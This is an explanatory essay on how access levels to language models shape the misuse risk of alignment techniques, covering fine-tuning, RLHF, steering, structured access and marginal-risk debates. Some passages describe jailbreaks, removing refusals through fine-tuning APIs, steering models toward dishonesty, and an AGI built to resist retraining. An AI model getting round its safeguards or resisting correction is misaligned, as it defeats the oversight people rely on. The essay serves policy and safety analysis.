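# How model access shapes the misuse risk of alignment techniques

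## Levels of access and the people who have them

A person's access level is what they can do with a large language model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest models and give people different levels of access to them. Most people type questions into a chat window. Some businesses pay the developer to retrain a model on their own examples, and a few researchers can look at the numbers inside a model while it runs. Anyone can download certain models and run them on their own machines.

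Access levels matter to AI safety partly because alignment techniques, which make an AI system try to do what its designers or users want, can also serve people who want something harmful. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that how much an alignment technique raises this misuse risk depends mainly on who can misuse it, and so on access. Judging that claim requires some idea of what a model consists of and who can access which parts.

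### One request, followed through a model

The text a user types, such as "What is the biggest ocean?", is the prompt. Before it reaches the model, the company running the service usually adds its own text, called a system prompt, to set the model's role and rules. It may also run the request through a filter, a separate program that looks for signs of harmful intent. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers.

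Those lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by other numbers stored in the model, called weights, then adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the new numbers on. Large models have billions of weights, which stay the same from one request to the next. The numbers that pass through the layers are called activations, and they depend on the input, so a question about oceans and a question about tax produce different activations from the same weights.

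After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The service turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the stack again for the next one. A second filter may check the answer before the user sees it. A user who can only type prompts sees just the prompt and the answer that comes back. With a copy of the weights and enough hardware, someone can run the whole process themselves and leave out the system prompt and both filters.

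### How developers train a model

Training sets the weights. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a study for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, relays a picture of training in which the network is a set of many knobs wired together. The trainer shows the network an input and a desired output, measures how far off the network's output was, and turns the knobs slightly to reduce the error. In the first and most expensive stage, the input is a stretch of text and the desired output is the token that came next. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text, including text that explains how to do harm. Later, much cheaper stages turn this predictor into an assistant.

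Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of those later stages. The trainer collects example conversations and, as Google Cloud describes it, adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and the examples. Microsoft's guide for business customers, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, illustrates this with a chatbot that is factual but sarcastic. In one example, the chatbot is asked about the biggest ocean, answers that it is the Pacific, and adds, "It's not like it's a small pond or anything." With enough examples like this, the model is also sarcastic when answering questions that were not in the training data. Microsoft's service needs at least ten examples to start a job, but the company recommends hundreds or thousands. Developers also use this method with examples of refusals, as one part of safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

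In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers from the model and mark the better one. The trainer uses these comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how people would rate it. The main model then repeatedly writes answers to batches of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually aim for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims can conflict, since the most helpful answer to a dangerous question is not harmless. Two common variants are direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons without a reward model, and constitutional AI, which uses a language model in place of the human judges.

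Representation engineering can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Researchers find a pattern in the model's activations that correlates with a trait, such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model runs. This second step is called steering. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that it works in both directions, so a person who can make a model more honest this way can also make it less honest.

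### What each level allows

Prompt-only access, also called inference access, means a user can only send inputs and receive outputs. The model stays on computers run by the developer or a hosting company, so the developer can record exchanges, filter them, limit how many requests a user makes and close accounts. These measures and safety training make up a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked.

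Prompt-only access gives some users more control than others. In a chat window, the company picks most of the settings. A programmer who reaches the model through an API, an interface for other software, can often write the system prompt, choose how long the model reasons before it answers, and connect it to tools. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November 2026 list four levels of reasoning effort for Gemini 4 Neon, along with web search, code execution and the ability to operate a computer. A model that can search and run code lets a misuser do more than one that only writes, even though none of these options involves access to the weights.

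The same release notes show how finely a developer can control access at this level. Google sells a "permissive" variant of the model for defensive cybersecurity, but only to approved customers. Since 11 November, companies that resell access can also attach an anonymised label to each end user's requests, which lets Google act against one abuser without cutting off the reseller's whole project.

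A fine-tuning API is a service that retrains a hosted model on a customer's data while the developer keeps the weights. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer then sends prompts to the altered model. Some services accept more than examples. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes one in which customers supply prompts and their own scoring rule, which can be a language model, and Google runs the reinforcement learning loop on Gemini 3.5 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

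The developer keeps much control here because the training data and the altered model both sit on its servers. When a customer pauses a training job, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before the partly trained model can be deployed. Developers also choose which models to offer for fine-tuning, and they often leave out the newest. Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, ten days after it released the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon. Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation only.

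A developer can also withdraw this level of access. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, narrowed it again on 2 July, and will stop accepting any new jobs on 6 January 2027. Customers can keep using the models they have tuned until OpenAI retires the base model.

Access to activations lets a person read the numbers that pass between a model's layers and overwrite them while the model runs. Developers of closed models mostly keep this access to themselves. It is easy to get for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, because a third party can host one and expose its internals. Neuronpedia, a public website for studying how models work inside, lets visitors steer several open-weight models. Visitors to such a site don't download the model, so the operator can still monitor what they do and block their access.

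Anyone who has the weights also has every lower level of access. They can send prompts, retrain the model, and read and change its activations. The weights include the effects of safety training, but the holder can train the model further. Outside filters, usage logs and account bans do not come with the weights. The developer cannot take back a release, and as Brammer recounts, even a restricted release can leak. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked online a week after it began taking requests.

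The ladder is only approximate, because neither of its two middle rungs includes the other. Fine-tuning customers change a model's weights without seeing its activations. Neuronpedia lets visitors change activations, but they don't retrain the model. The ladder also ranks what people can do to the same model, while in practice different people have access to different models. Downloaders have complete control over their models, but these trail the best closed ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the gap at between four and eight months.

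### Other ways to divide access

Brammer uses seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. At level 0 nothing leaves the developer, and at level 1 the developer publishes a paper about the model. Level 2 is access by prompt, and level 3 adds some insight into the model's components or training. Level 4 is a download that requires registration, level 5 is a download without registration, and level 6 is a download with every component public. The scale is based on what a developer releases, so it has three levels for downloads but none for a fine-tuning API. Brammer assumes that controls prevent fine-tuning at level 3, and every higher level is a download.

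*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more recent scale, with three levels of access for outside evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities. At the lowest level, AL1 ("black-box"), evaluators send prompts and read outputs. AL2 ("grey-box") also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind each token. AL3 ("white-box") adds full access to view and change activations, and lets evaluators train the model with a custom loss function, the formula that defines what counts as an error.

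That order agrees with the ladder above, but AL1 evaluators, unlike the public, can query a version of the model without harmlessness training and switch off the filters. Although they only send prompts, they don't need a jailbreak. We can therefore infer little about misuse from an access level without also knowing which version of the model a person is prompting and which safeguards are in place. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has drawn up an Access–Risk Matrix for third parties who work with closed models.

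### Who has what

The general public and most businesses have prompt-only access. Some business customers also have a fine-tuning API. Vetted partners typically have prompt-only access to a stronger or less restricted model. Google provides its cybersecurity variants to customers approved through its Fairwind Program. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, to approved partners in its Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

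Outside evaluators are harder to assign to a level because the access they get differs from the access they should get. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving evaluators "adequate access" (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, 2025). The code's examples include access to activations and to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. In January 2026, though, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, says such access is necessary now that models can tell when someone is testing them. Evaluators may also get no access before release. For example, the UK institute had tested earlier Anthropic models but did not get Mythos 5.1 in advance.

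Designers work at the developer and can train, alter and deploy the model at will. They have every level of access, including to versions the public never sees. Downloaders have the weights of open-weight models, and thieves have the weights of a closed model that they or someone else copied without permission. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung analyse only users and designers because they consider a thief to be effectively in a designer's position. That seems right about what a thief can do to the model, but not about the staff and computing power a thief has to do it.

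### Techniques and the access they need

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare the access required for jailbreaking, RLHF and representation engineering. RLHF and representation engineering are alignment techniques, while jailbreaking is a way around alignment. The table lists jailbreaking separately and adds the other training methods.

| Technique | Least access needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
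| Jailbreak (a way around alignment) | Prompt-only | Anyone who can use the model, including the public |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning API | Business customers where the developer offers it; designers; downloaders; thieves |
| RLHF and direct preference optimisation | Fine-tuning API that accepts comparisons or a scoring rule | Some business customers, on selected models; designers; downloaders; thieves |
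| Constitutional AI | Fine-tuning API that accepts a language model's judgements | Some business customers, on selected models; designers; downloaders; thieves |
| Representation engineering | Activations | Designers; downloaders; thieves; for some open-weight models, anyone who visits a site that hosts them |

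## The case that access decides who can misuse a technique

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss access as part of a larger question, which is whether alignment work lowers the risk of a takeover by artificial general intelligence (AGI) but increases misuse. They define AGI as future AI that outperforms humans in virtually every cognitive task. Such a system may take power away from humanity if it has goals its designers did not intend, but if it does what people want, one group may use it to take power away from everyone else. They think the same tradeoff may exist for current models, with less at stake.

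Simon Friederich, another philosopher, argued that the tradeoff follows from what "aligned" means. An aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, so its operators can turn it on others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this inference is hasty. They argue that a system is always aligned to some group, and that it endangers people outside the group because it gives their interests no weight. In principle, the designers could leave nobody outside by choosing a group that includes everyone whose interests count morally. In practice, other people may overwrite what the designers did if they can get access to the same model and techniques.

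### The argument, step by step

They don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Alignment techniques are general tools for changing how a model behaves.
2. Anyone who can apply such a tool can aim it at their own goals, even on a model that others have already aligned well.
3. Each technique requires a certain level of access to the model.
4. The way a company deploys its model settles who has which level.

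Deployment decisions largely determine who can misuse a technique. Two equally powerful techniques can carry very different risks if one requires only a chat window and the other requires access to the model's activations.

The claim that the tools are general has good support, some of it from the people who built them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They called the method very general and expected that it could also change a model's writing style, tone or personality. They also conceded that their methods "make it easier to train pernicious systems". They reasoned that each step from prompting to RLHF to constitutional AI makes it easier to train a model that behaves as its creators intend, and some creators intend harm. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a follow-up, describes both RLHF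 and constitutional AI as dual-use.

Ball and Hackemann (2026) make a parallel argument about censorship and manipulation in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. They cite a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers can train a model to refuse these prompts with the same technique they use to train it to refuse questions about bombs.

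Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung rely on the three cases in the table above to link techniques to access: a jailbreak needs only prompts, RLHF needs at least a fine-tuning API, and representation engineering needs access to the activations. They consider open weights the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse because it gives everyone interested the most complete access.

The argument is strongest when it is about who cannot misuse a technique. A person with only a chat window cannot run RLHF on the model behind it, however skilled they are. The argument is less useful for predicting which people with access will manage to misuse a technique, since that also takes money and expertise. The concession by Bai and colleagues is about these other requirements. They point out that the supervised part of their method may be particularly accessible because it doesn't need an efficient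 reinforcement learning set-up, and that the method as a whole needs less human feedback. If a hundred people already hold a model's weights, a cheaper technique lets more of them retrain it without changing anyone's access.

Ball and Hackemann rate methods of control separately by the access, computing power and expertise they require, and by how deeply they change a model. Rewriting the system prompt requires only control over the running service and almost no resources, but the change is superficial. Retraining a finished model, in their scheme, requires the weights and moderate to high resources, and the change persists. Filtering the data before the first stage of training requires access to the whole training pipeline and enormous resources, and it alters what the model knows. In their ratings, the methods that require the most access also require the most resources and change the model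 most deeply.

### Three routes from alignment to misuse

Each of the three cases involves a different way that alignment work could lead to misuse. A technique may make a model useful enough to be worth misusing, let someone redirect the model toward a new goal, or have flaws that someone can exploit. Access affects each of these risks differently.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hold that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, and often perhaps impossible, without any prior alignment, because alignment techniques make an AI system predictable and useful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had noticed the same thing early on in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), where they used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They reported that this improved helpfulness more than making the model a hundred times larger,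 but warned that better instruction-following also makes a model easier to misuse. When they told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

Bai and colleagues took 64 prompts that people had written to draw out harmful answers, sampled 256 responses to each, and had a language model score the harmfulness of the responses from 0 to 4. A model trained only to be helpful became more harmful as training went on, while models also trained to be harmless became less harmful. They warned that the scores might be poorly calibrated, but the opposite trends are what one would expect if helpfulness training creates a danger that harmlessness training has to contain.

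OpenAI let InstructGPT comply with harmful requests. Developers have since routinely trained models to refuse such requests, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this offsets some of the misuse risk. They still think a system without enough training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous, even with no harmlessness training. That is plausible for a model that can barely follow an instruction, but for a finished product, the net effect depends on how reliably it refuses harmful requests.

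This route requires only access to the finished model. The designers apply RLHF once, and everyone who can send a prompt gets the more useful assistant, even if they couldn't run RLHF themselves.

How far someone can misuse a model depends partly on how readily it accepts new instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment static if a system's goals match a group's goals at one moment, and dynamic if they still match after the group's goals change. A long plan for misuse would usually need dynamic alignment, since the planner has to keep redirecting the system. They leave open whether current techniques produce static or dynamic alignment.

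The argument from access fits re-aiming best. The misuser applies the technique personally, to replace the goals or habits the designers chose, and cannot start without the right level of access. Corrigibility, a long-standing aim of safety research, may make re-aiming easier. A corrigible system lets people correct it, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that whoever gains control of the correction process can repurpose the system for anything.

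The paper also mentions in a footnote that someone might take techniques developed for a well-guarded system and use them to align a different system with malicious goals. This misuse depends on access to the second system, so restricting the first does nothing to prevent it if another model of similar ability is easier to access.

Flaws in alignment techniques are harder to classify. Safety training is imperfect, and a jailbreak can exploit this using only prompts. But as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, a technique does not make misuse more likely just by failing to prevent it.

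A flaw in an alignment technique adds to the misuse risk when the technique also makes the model more useful. Training might make a system controllable enough to carry out someone's plan without making it resist the wrong person's plan. Flaws can also do harm through false confidence, though they raise this possibility only to set it aside. A developer that overrates its safety training might release a dangerous model to the public when it should have limited access to a few vetted customers, in which case the flawed technique has changed who has access.

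### The exemption for robustness research

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make an exception for research on robustness, which tries to keep an AI system's behavior reliable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. They see no path from this research to a misuse catastrophe as direct as those from RLHF and representation engineering, because it aims only to make a model's existing behavior more stable, not to change what the model does. Successful robustness research could prevent jailbreaks without giving anyone a new way to redirect the model.

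The exemption seems right for misuse by users, though how well robust training holds up against an attacker who has the weights is a separate question. It is less clear for misuse by whoever chose the behavior. Ball and Hackemann note that a more accurate filter is also a more effective censor. They describe a view on which jailbreaks are a kind of insurance, like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that nobody can redirect a perfectly robust system, which is a problem if its original goals were bad. They classify this as misalignment, but it would be misuse if a designer had chosen those goals on purpose.

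### The same idea as policy

People who study how to release AI systems had used a version of this argument for some years. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observed that AI is dual-use on two levels, because people can use a system directly for harm and can also modify a system built only for good purposes. A developer therefore needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, either through the model's training or through procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. This is premise 2 from the developer's side, since safety training is much less useful if the recipient can train it away.

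Shevlane's solution is structured access, which lets people use a model without giving them a copy. People can copy a file of weights like any other information and, on the right computer, use it as a tool. Withholding part of that information seldom blocks bad uses while allowing good ones. When Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT, they left out the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive output. Users who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, and the others couldn't run it at all. A developer who keeps the model on a server can set separate rules for particular uses and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

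Structured access can allow much more than prompting. Shevlane suggested that customers could fine-tune a hosted model after the developer had vetted their changes. Outside researchers could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. When Shevlane wrote, OpenAI was still planning to let customers fine-tune GPT-3. Several companies have since offered fine-tuning, and OpenAI is already closing its service.

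In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the options for releasing a system in six steps, from least to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. As release becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study a system more easily, but the developer has less control over the risks. Solaiman noted that attackers can exploit some systems through queries alone, and that safety controls are easier to weaken or disable when a system can be downloaded.

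Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Premise 4 should therefore say that companies choose a level of access but can't always maintain it.

Both authors took seriously the objection that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Shevlane also doubted that open release spreads power in the relevant sense, because it leaves each person free to use the technology but gives nobody a say over how others use it. The first reply works only if a government or independent body does set the rules. Until then, the developer decides who gets access and keeps the highest level for itself.

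In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people can actually use it). Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but they estimated that running even a compressed version locally required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. Renting hardware or using a smaller model costs less. By contrast, an easy interface lets malicious people with few computer skills use a closed model.

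*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies the idea to cybersecurity. It sets out three approaches for developers: promote access to lower-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the riskiest to all but a few defenders. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) likewise treats misuse largely as a problem of access. It proposes keeping malicious people away from dangerous capabilities by securing the weights, monitoring use and limiting some models to vetted groups. But it defines misuse as harm a user causes against the developer's intent, which leaves out harm the developer intends.

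### An example with invented numbers

Solaiman and colleagues write that as more people gain access to a system, the number who benefit and the number of potential malicious actors both rise. A small calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how this interacts with the level of access.

Suppose that at every level of access, one person in a million is malicious and makes one attempt. The expected number of misuses is the number of people times the malicious share times the chance that an attempt succeeds. Expected harm is that number times the damage per success. In the last column, a success by a chat user or a fine-tuning customer does one unit of damage, and a success by an insider does 10,000.

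| Who | People | Malicious people (expected) | Chance of success | Expected misuses | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat users | 100 million | 100 | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning customers | 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Insiders | 1,000 | 0.001 | 100% | 0.001 | 10 |

Chat users, who have the least access, cause the most misuse incidents. They almost always fail, but there are so many of them that they cause over 20 times as many incidents as fine-tuning customers and 2,000 times as many as insiders. When the groups are ranked by total harm instead, insiders move from last place to first. They overtake chat users if an insider's success does more than 2,000 times the damage of a chat user's. A ratio that large is not absurd when comparing a stolen election with a jailbroken chatbot.

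The same figures show why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry most about open weights. If the developer published the model, the 100 malicious chat users in the top row could download it. If all of them had the skill and hardware to remove its safeguards, and then succeeded every time, as in the bottom row, the expected number of misuses would rise from 2 to 100.

Real risk assessments can have a similar structure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates the yearly risk from an AI assistant using the expected number of attempts, the time attackers invest, their chance of success and the damage per success. It also includes the chance of success with no assistant. The success rates in the table should therefore count only what the model adds, because damage that a person could have done without the model is not evidence against it.

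The weakest assumption is that every group has the same share of malicious people. Developers vet insiders, which should lower the share among them, but a foreign intelligence service has more reason to recruit an insider than a random chat user. And someone who learns that fine-tuning works 90% of the time has a reason to become a fine-tuning customer. If fine-tuning customers were about 22 times as likely to be malicious as chat users, the two groups would cause the same number of misuses.

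## Three objections to ranking techniques by access

The calculation above lists chat users, fine-tuning customers and insiders in separate rows, which implies that level of access determines how dangerous each group could be. Critics raise three objections. Some think people with different levels of access can do much the same things. Others think the harm depends mostly on facts outside the model. The third objection is that the ranking may be correct but still lead to bad policy, because restricting access leaves a few people with all of it.

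### Do the levels separate people?

A business that fine-tunes a model through an API never gets access to the weights. Even so, Peter Henderson, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argue that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is much closer in risk to an open model than to a closed model without one. They make this argument in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

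Developers often cite their safeguards when they argue that a model is safe enough for the public. If a customer can train the refusals away, that argument no longer applies to the retrained model. In tests on two models from 2023, researchers found that removing the refusals was about as cheap through OpenAI's service as on downloaded weights. They concluded that retraining had mostly exposed behavior the models were already capable of. Someone who removes the safety training from downloaded weights gets access to the same behavior.

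Henderson and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to focus less on whether models are open or closed and more on overseeing how people use them. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) finds a similar gap in European rules. Under EU guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Removing safety training takes too little computing power to count as significant, although it may be the most dangerous modification.

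Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung partly concede the objection, writing in a footnote that users who can fine-tune through an API are "in a similar position to designers", particularly if the weights are also public. They already treat people who steal a model as designers. That leaves two groups, people who can only send prompts and everyone else, which makes the difference between RLHF and representation engineering matter less. A developer gains little by withholding access to the activations if a customer can pay for a fine-tuning job that stops the model from refusing.

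Someone who holds the access view can accept most of this. Henderson and colleagues worry about fine-tuning APIs because these give customers a new way to change the model, and therefore more access. If the brief is right, the fine-tuning API belongs nearer the top of the ranking, but access still determines who can misuse a technique.

A fine-tuning API also gives users far less than an open model does. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart, and a fine-tuning API offers only one of them, customisation, within limits the developer sets. The developer can still apply filters to the retrained model and ban accounts.

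These controls may not work. According to the brief, no measure known in January 2024 was guaranteed to prevent harmful customisation. But a control that caught most attempts, and left the company with the customer's name and payment details, would still make a fine-tuning API much safer than a download.

### Is access the right thing to measure?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an email reminding a colleague about a deadline and telling them to click on a link. This could be an ordinary email or a phishing attack, depending on the page behind the link, which the model isn't shown. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, use phishing as their main example in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on its context, and that a person planning harm can leave that context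 out of the prompt. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse all requests for emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor think much the same is true of more serious misuse. A would-be bioterrorist has to obtain materials and keep cells alive in a laboratory, and most of the questions this raises are about synthetic biology in general. A model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping. Someone running a disinformation campaign can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

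The phisher needs only prompts, without a jailbreak, and would gain little from a higher level of access because the model was already willing to help. Ranking techniques by access handles this case poorly because it largely compares methods for getting past safeguards or redirecting a model, and the safeguards didn't block the phisher.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse such requests. They originally put non-consensual intimate images of adults in the same category, then changed their minds when a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person in the picture consented. A developer can still make its model refuse to produce any nudity. This blocks some legitimate uses, but that is much easier to accept than a model that won't write emails.

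For most other misuse, they want defences at the point where an attacker uses the output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious websites work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

#### What a model adds

If a model is only one ingredient in an attack, it is natural to ask how much difference it makes. Kapoor and colleagues, a group that includes Narayanan, call this the marginal risk. For any particular kind of misuse, they want an analyst to work through six steps:

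1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to that risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete analysis may still be right about the danger, but it doesn't establish on its own that open models increased the risk.

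They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the team knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people, altered without their consent, to be considerable, and found plausible defences hard to identify. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but an open image model could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already real victims.

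In both cases, the misuser holds the weights, but the risk is very different, so it is hard to infer the risk from the level of access alone.

The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time with a search engine, 14% with a closed model and 15% with open weights (these numbers are invented). Publishing the weights then adds five percentage points compared with having no AI, but only one compared with a closed model that people can already misuse. Someone who assumes that closed models are perfectly safe will attribute all five points to the release. Kapoor and colleagues warn against this assumption.

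Their assessment of software flaws dates from February 2024, and models have become far more capable since. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. That is a reason to redo the estimates, but it doesn't undermine the method, which its designers expected people to reapply as models improved. They also noted that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't settle whether to release a model, and that it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

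#### From marginal risk to resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made the objection part of a broader outlook. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they criticize nonproliferation, the policy of limiting dangerous capabilities to a few actors, as brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They prefer resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous.

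Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also predict, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that highly capable models will continue to be widely available. If so, a defence that relies on restricting them will work only for a limited time. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner reaches a similar conclusion, though she takes very seriously the danger of catastrophic misuse that advancing AI creates. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that a strict nonproliferation regime would be ineffective and would damage people's freedom.

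#### What the host can see

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, so blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful. This is sensible, but it gives the access view little support, because Narayanan and Kapoor also think models are worth aligning and object to relying on that alignment.

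A better reply is that a company hosting a model can look at how each customer uses it. They concede that it is far easier to work out afterwards that an account is malicious than to build the same judgement into the model, because an analyst can read hundreds of requests together and may even have the resulting attack as evidence. For example, one email about a deadline looks innocent, but 500 of them addressed to strangers with the same link look suspicious. The customer also has to worry about losing the account or being prosecuted.

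The host therefore has some of the context that the model lacks. But that context only helps if the misuser needs the host, and someone running a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that developers had published very little about how well their monitoring worked, so the size of this advantage was unclear. In principle, though, restricting access gives the host this advantage even if the model never refuses anything.

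The marginal-risk argument also involves access. Kapoor and colleagues judged the risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, assuming that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. Developers who give a new model to approved defenders first are trying to keep that assumption true.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would probably accept much of the objection. They call misuse a sociotechnical problem and say it depends on people's motives, their other resources and how closely others watch them, as well as on access. The ranking is most useful when a request is recognisably dangerous or when only the best models can help. It is of little use for phishing emails, which almost any model can write.

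### Who is left with access?

Friederich, whose argument about the meaning of "aligned" came up earlier, sees the few people with full access to a closed model as the main danger, even though their small number looks reassuring if the worry is how many people could misuse it.

An aligned AGI would give its operators great power, perhaps more than any existing technology does, including nuclear weapons. They could use it to win wars or set up a dictatorship that nobody inside or outside the country could remove.

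An aligned AGI will help its operator break the rules if that is what the operator wants, which weakens the obvious safeguard of regulating who may operate it and for what. Suppose a democracy allows only elected leaders to use the AGI's most powerful functions, and sets strict rules. If a leader decided to break them, other people would have to stop the leader, who would have the AGI's help. Friederich compares such an AGI to an army that puts the leader's intentions above the law. Having several operators who keep each other in check might help, but Friederich doubts that such a balance would be stable, because an attack by AGI could be covert and easy to deny, unlike a nuclear attack, which crosses an obvious line.

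The danger of misuse also lasts longer than that of misalignment. Friederich treats misalignment as a risk of the transition to AGI, which falls close to zero once people know how to align such systems and do so. Misuse remains possible for as long as aligned AGI exists, since good operators can become corrupt or hand over to worse ones. If the chance of a catastrophic abuse were 1% every year, to use an invented figure, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Institutions might learn to reduce the yearly risk over time. But Friederich is right that a long run of good operators is little reassurance if a single bad one can cause a catastrophe.

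Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that designers could in principle align the AGI to a group that includes everyone. But if the AGI obeyed each member individually, a larger group would only mean more people who could turn it against the rest. It would have to serve the interests of the whole group and refuse any member who wants to harm the others, even if that member built it. Much of the disagreement with Friederich is about the word "aligned". Friederich wouldn't apply it to such a system, but proposes something quite similar, an AGI that is tied to no particular operator, respects everyone's rights and resists anyone who tries to take it over.

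Both designs remain vulnerable to anyone who can retrain the system. Designers could try to build an AGI that resists retraining, but it would lack the corrigibility that safety researchers want.

#### The objection applied to current models

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, raises a similar worry about existing models, arguing that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk elsewhere. Most countries can't train a leading model. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered specialised AI chips. In the remaining countries, a downloaded model is one of the few kinds of AI that a foreign company doesn't control. If governments restrict downloads, Gomes expects people to use unofficial tools, depend more on foreign cloud services or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation.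 The authorities would then see less of what people were doing.

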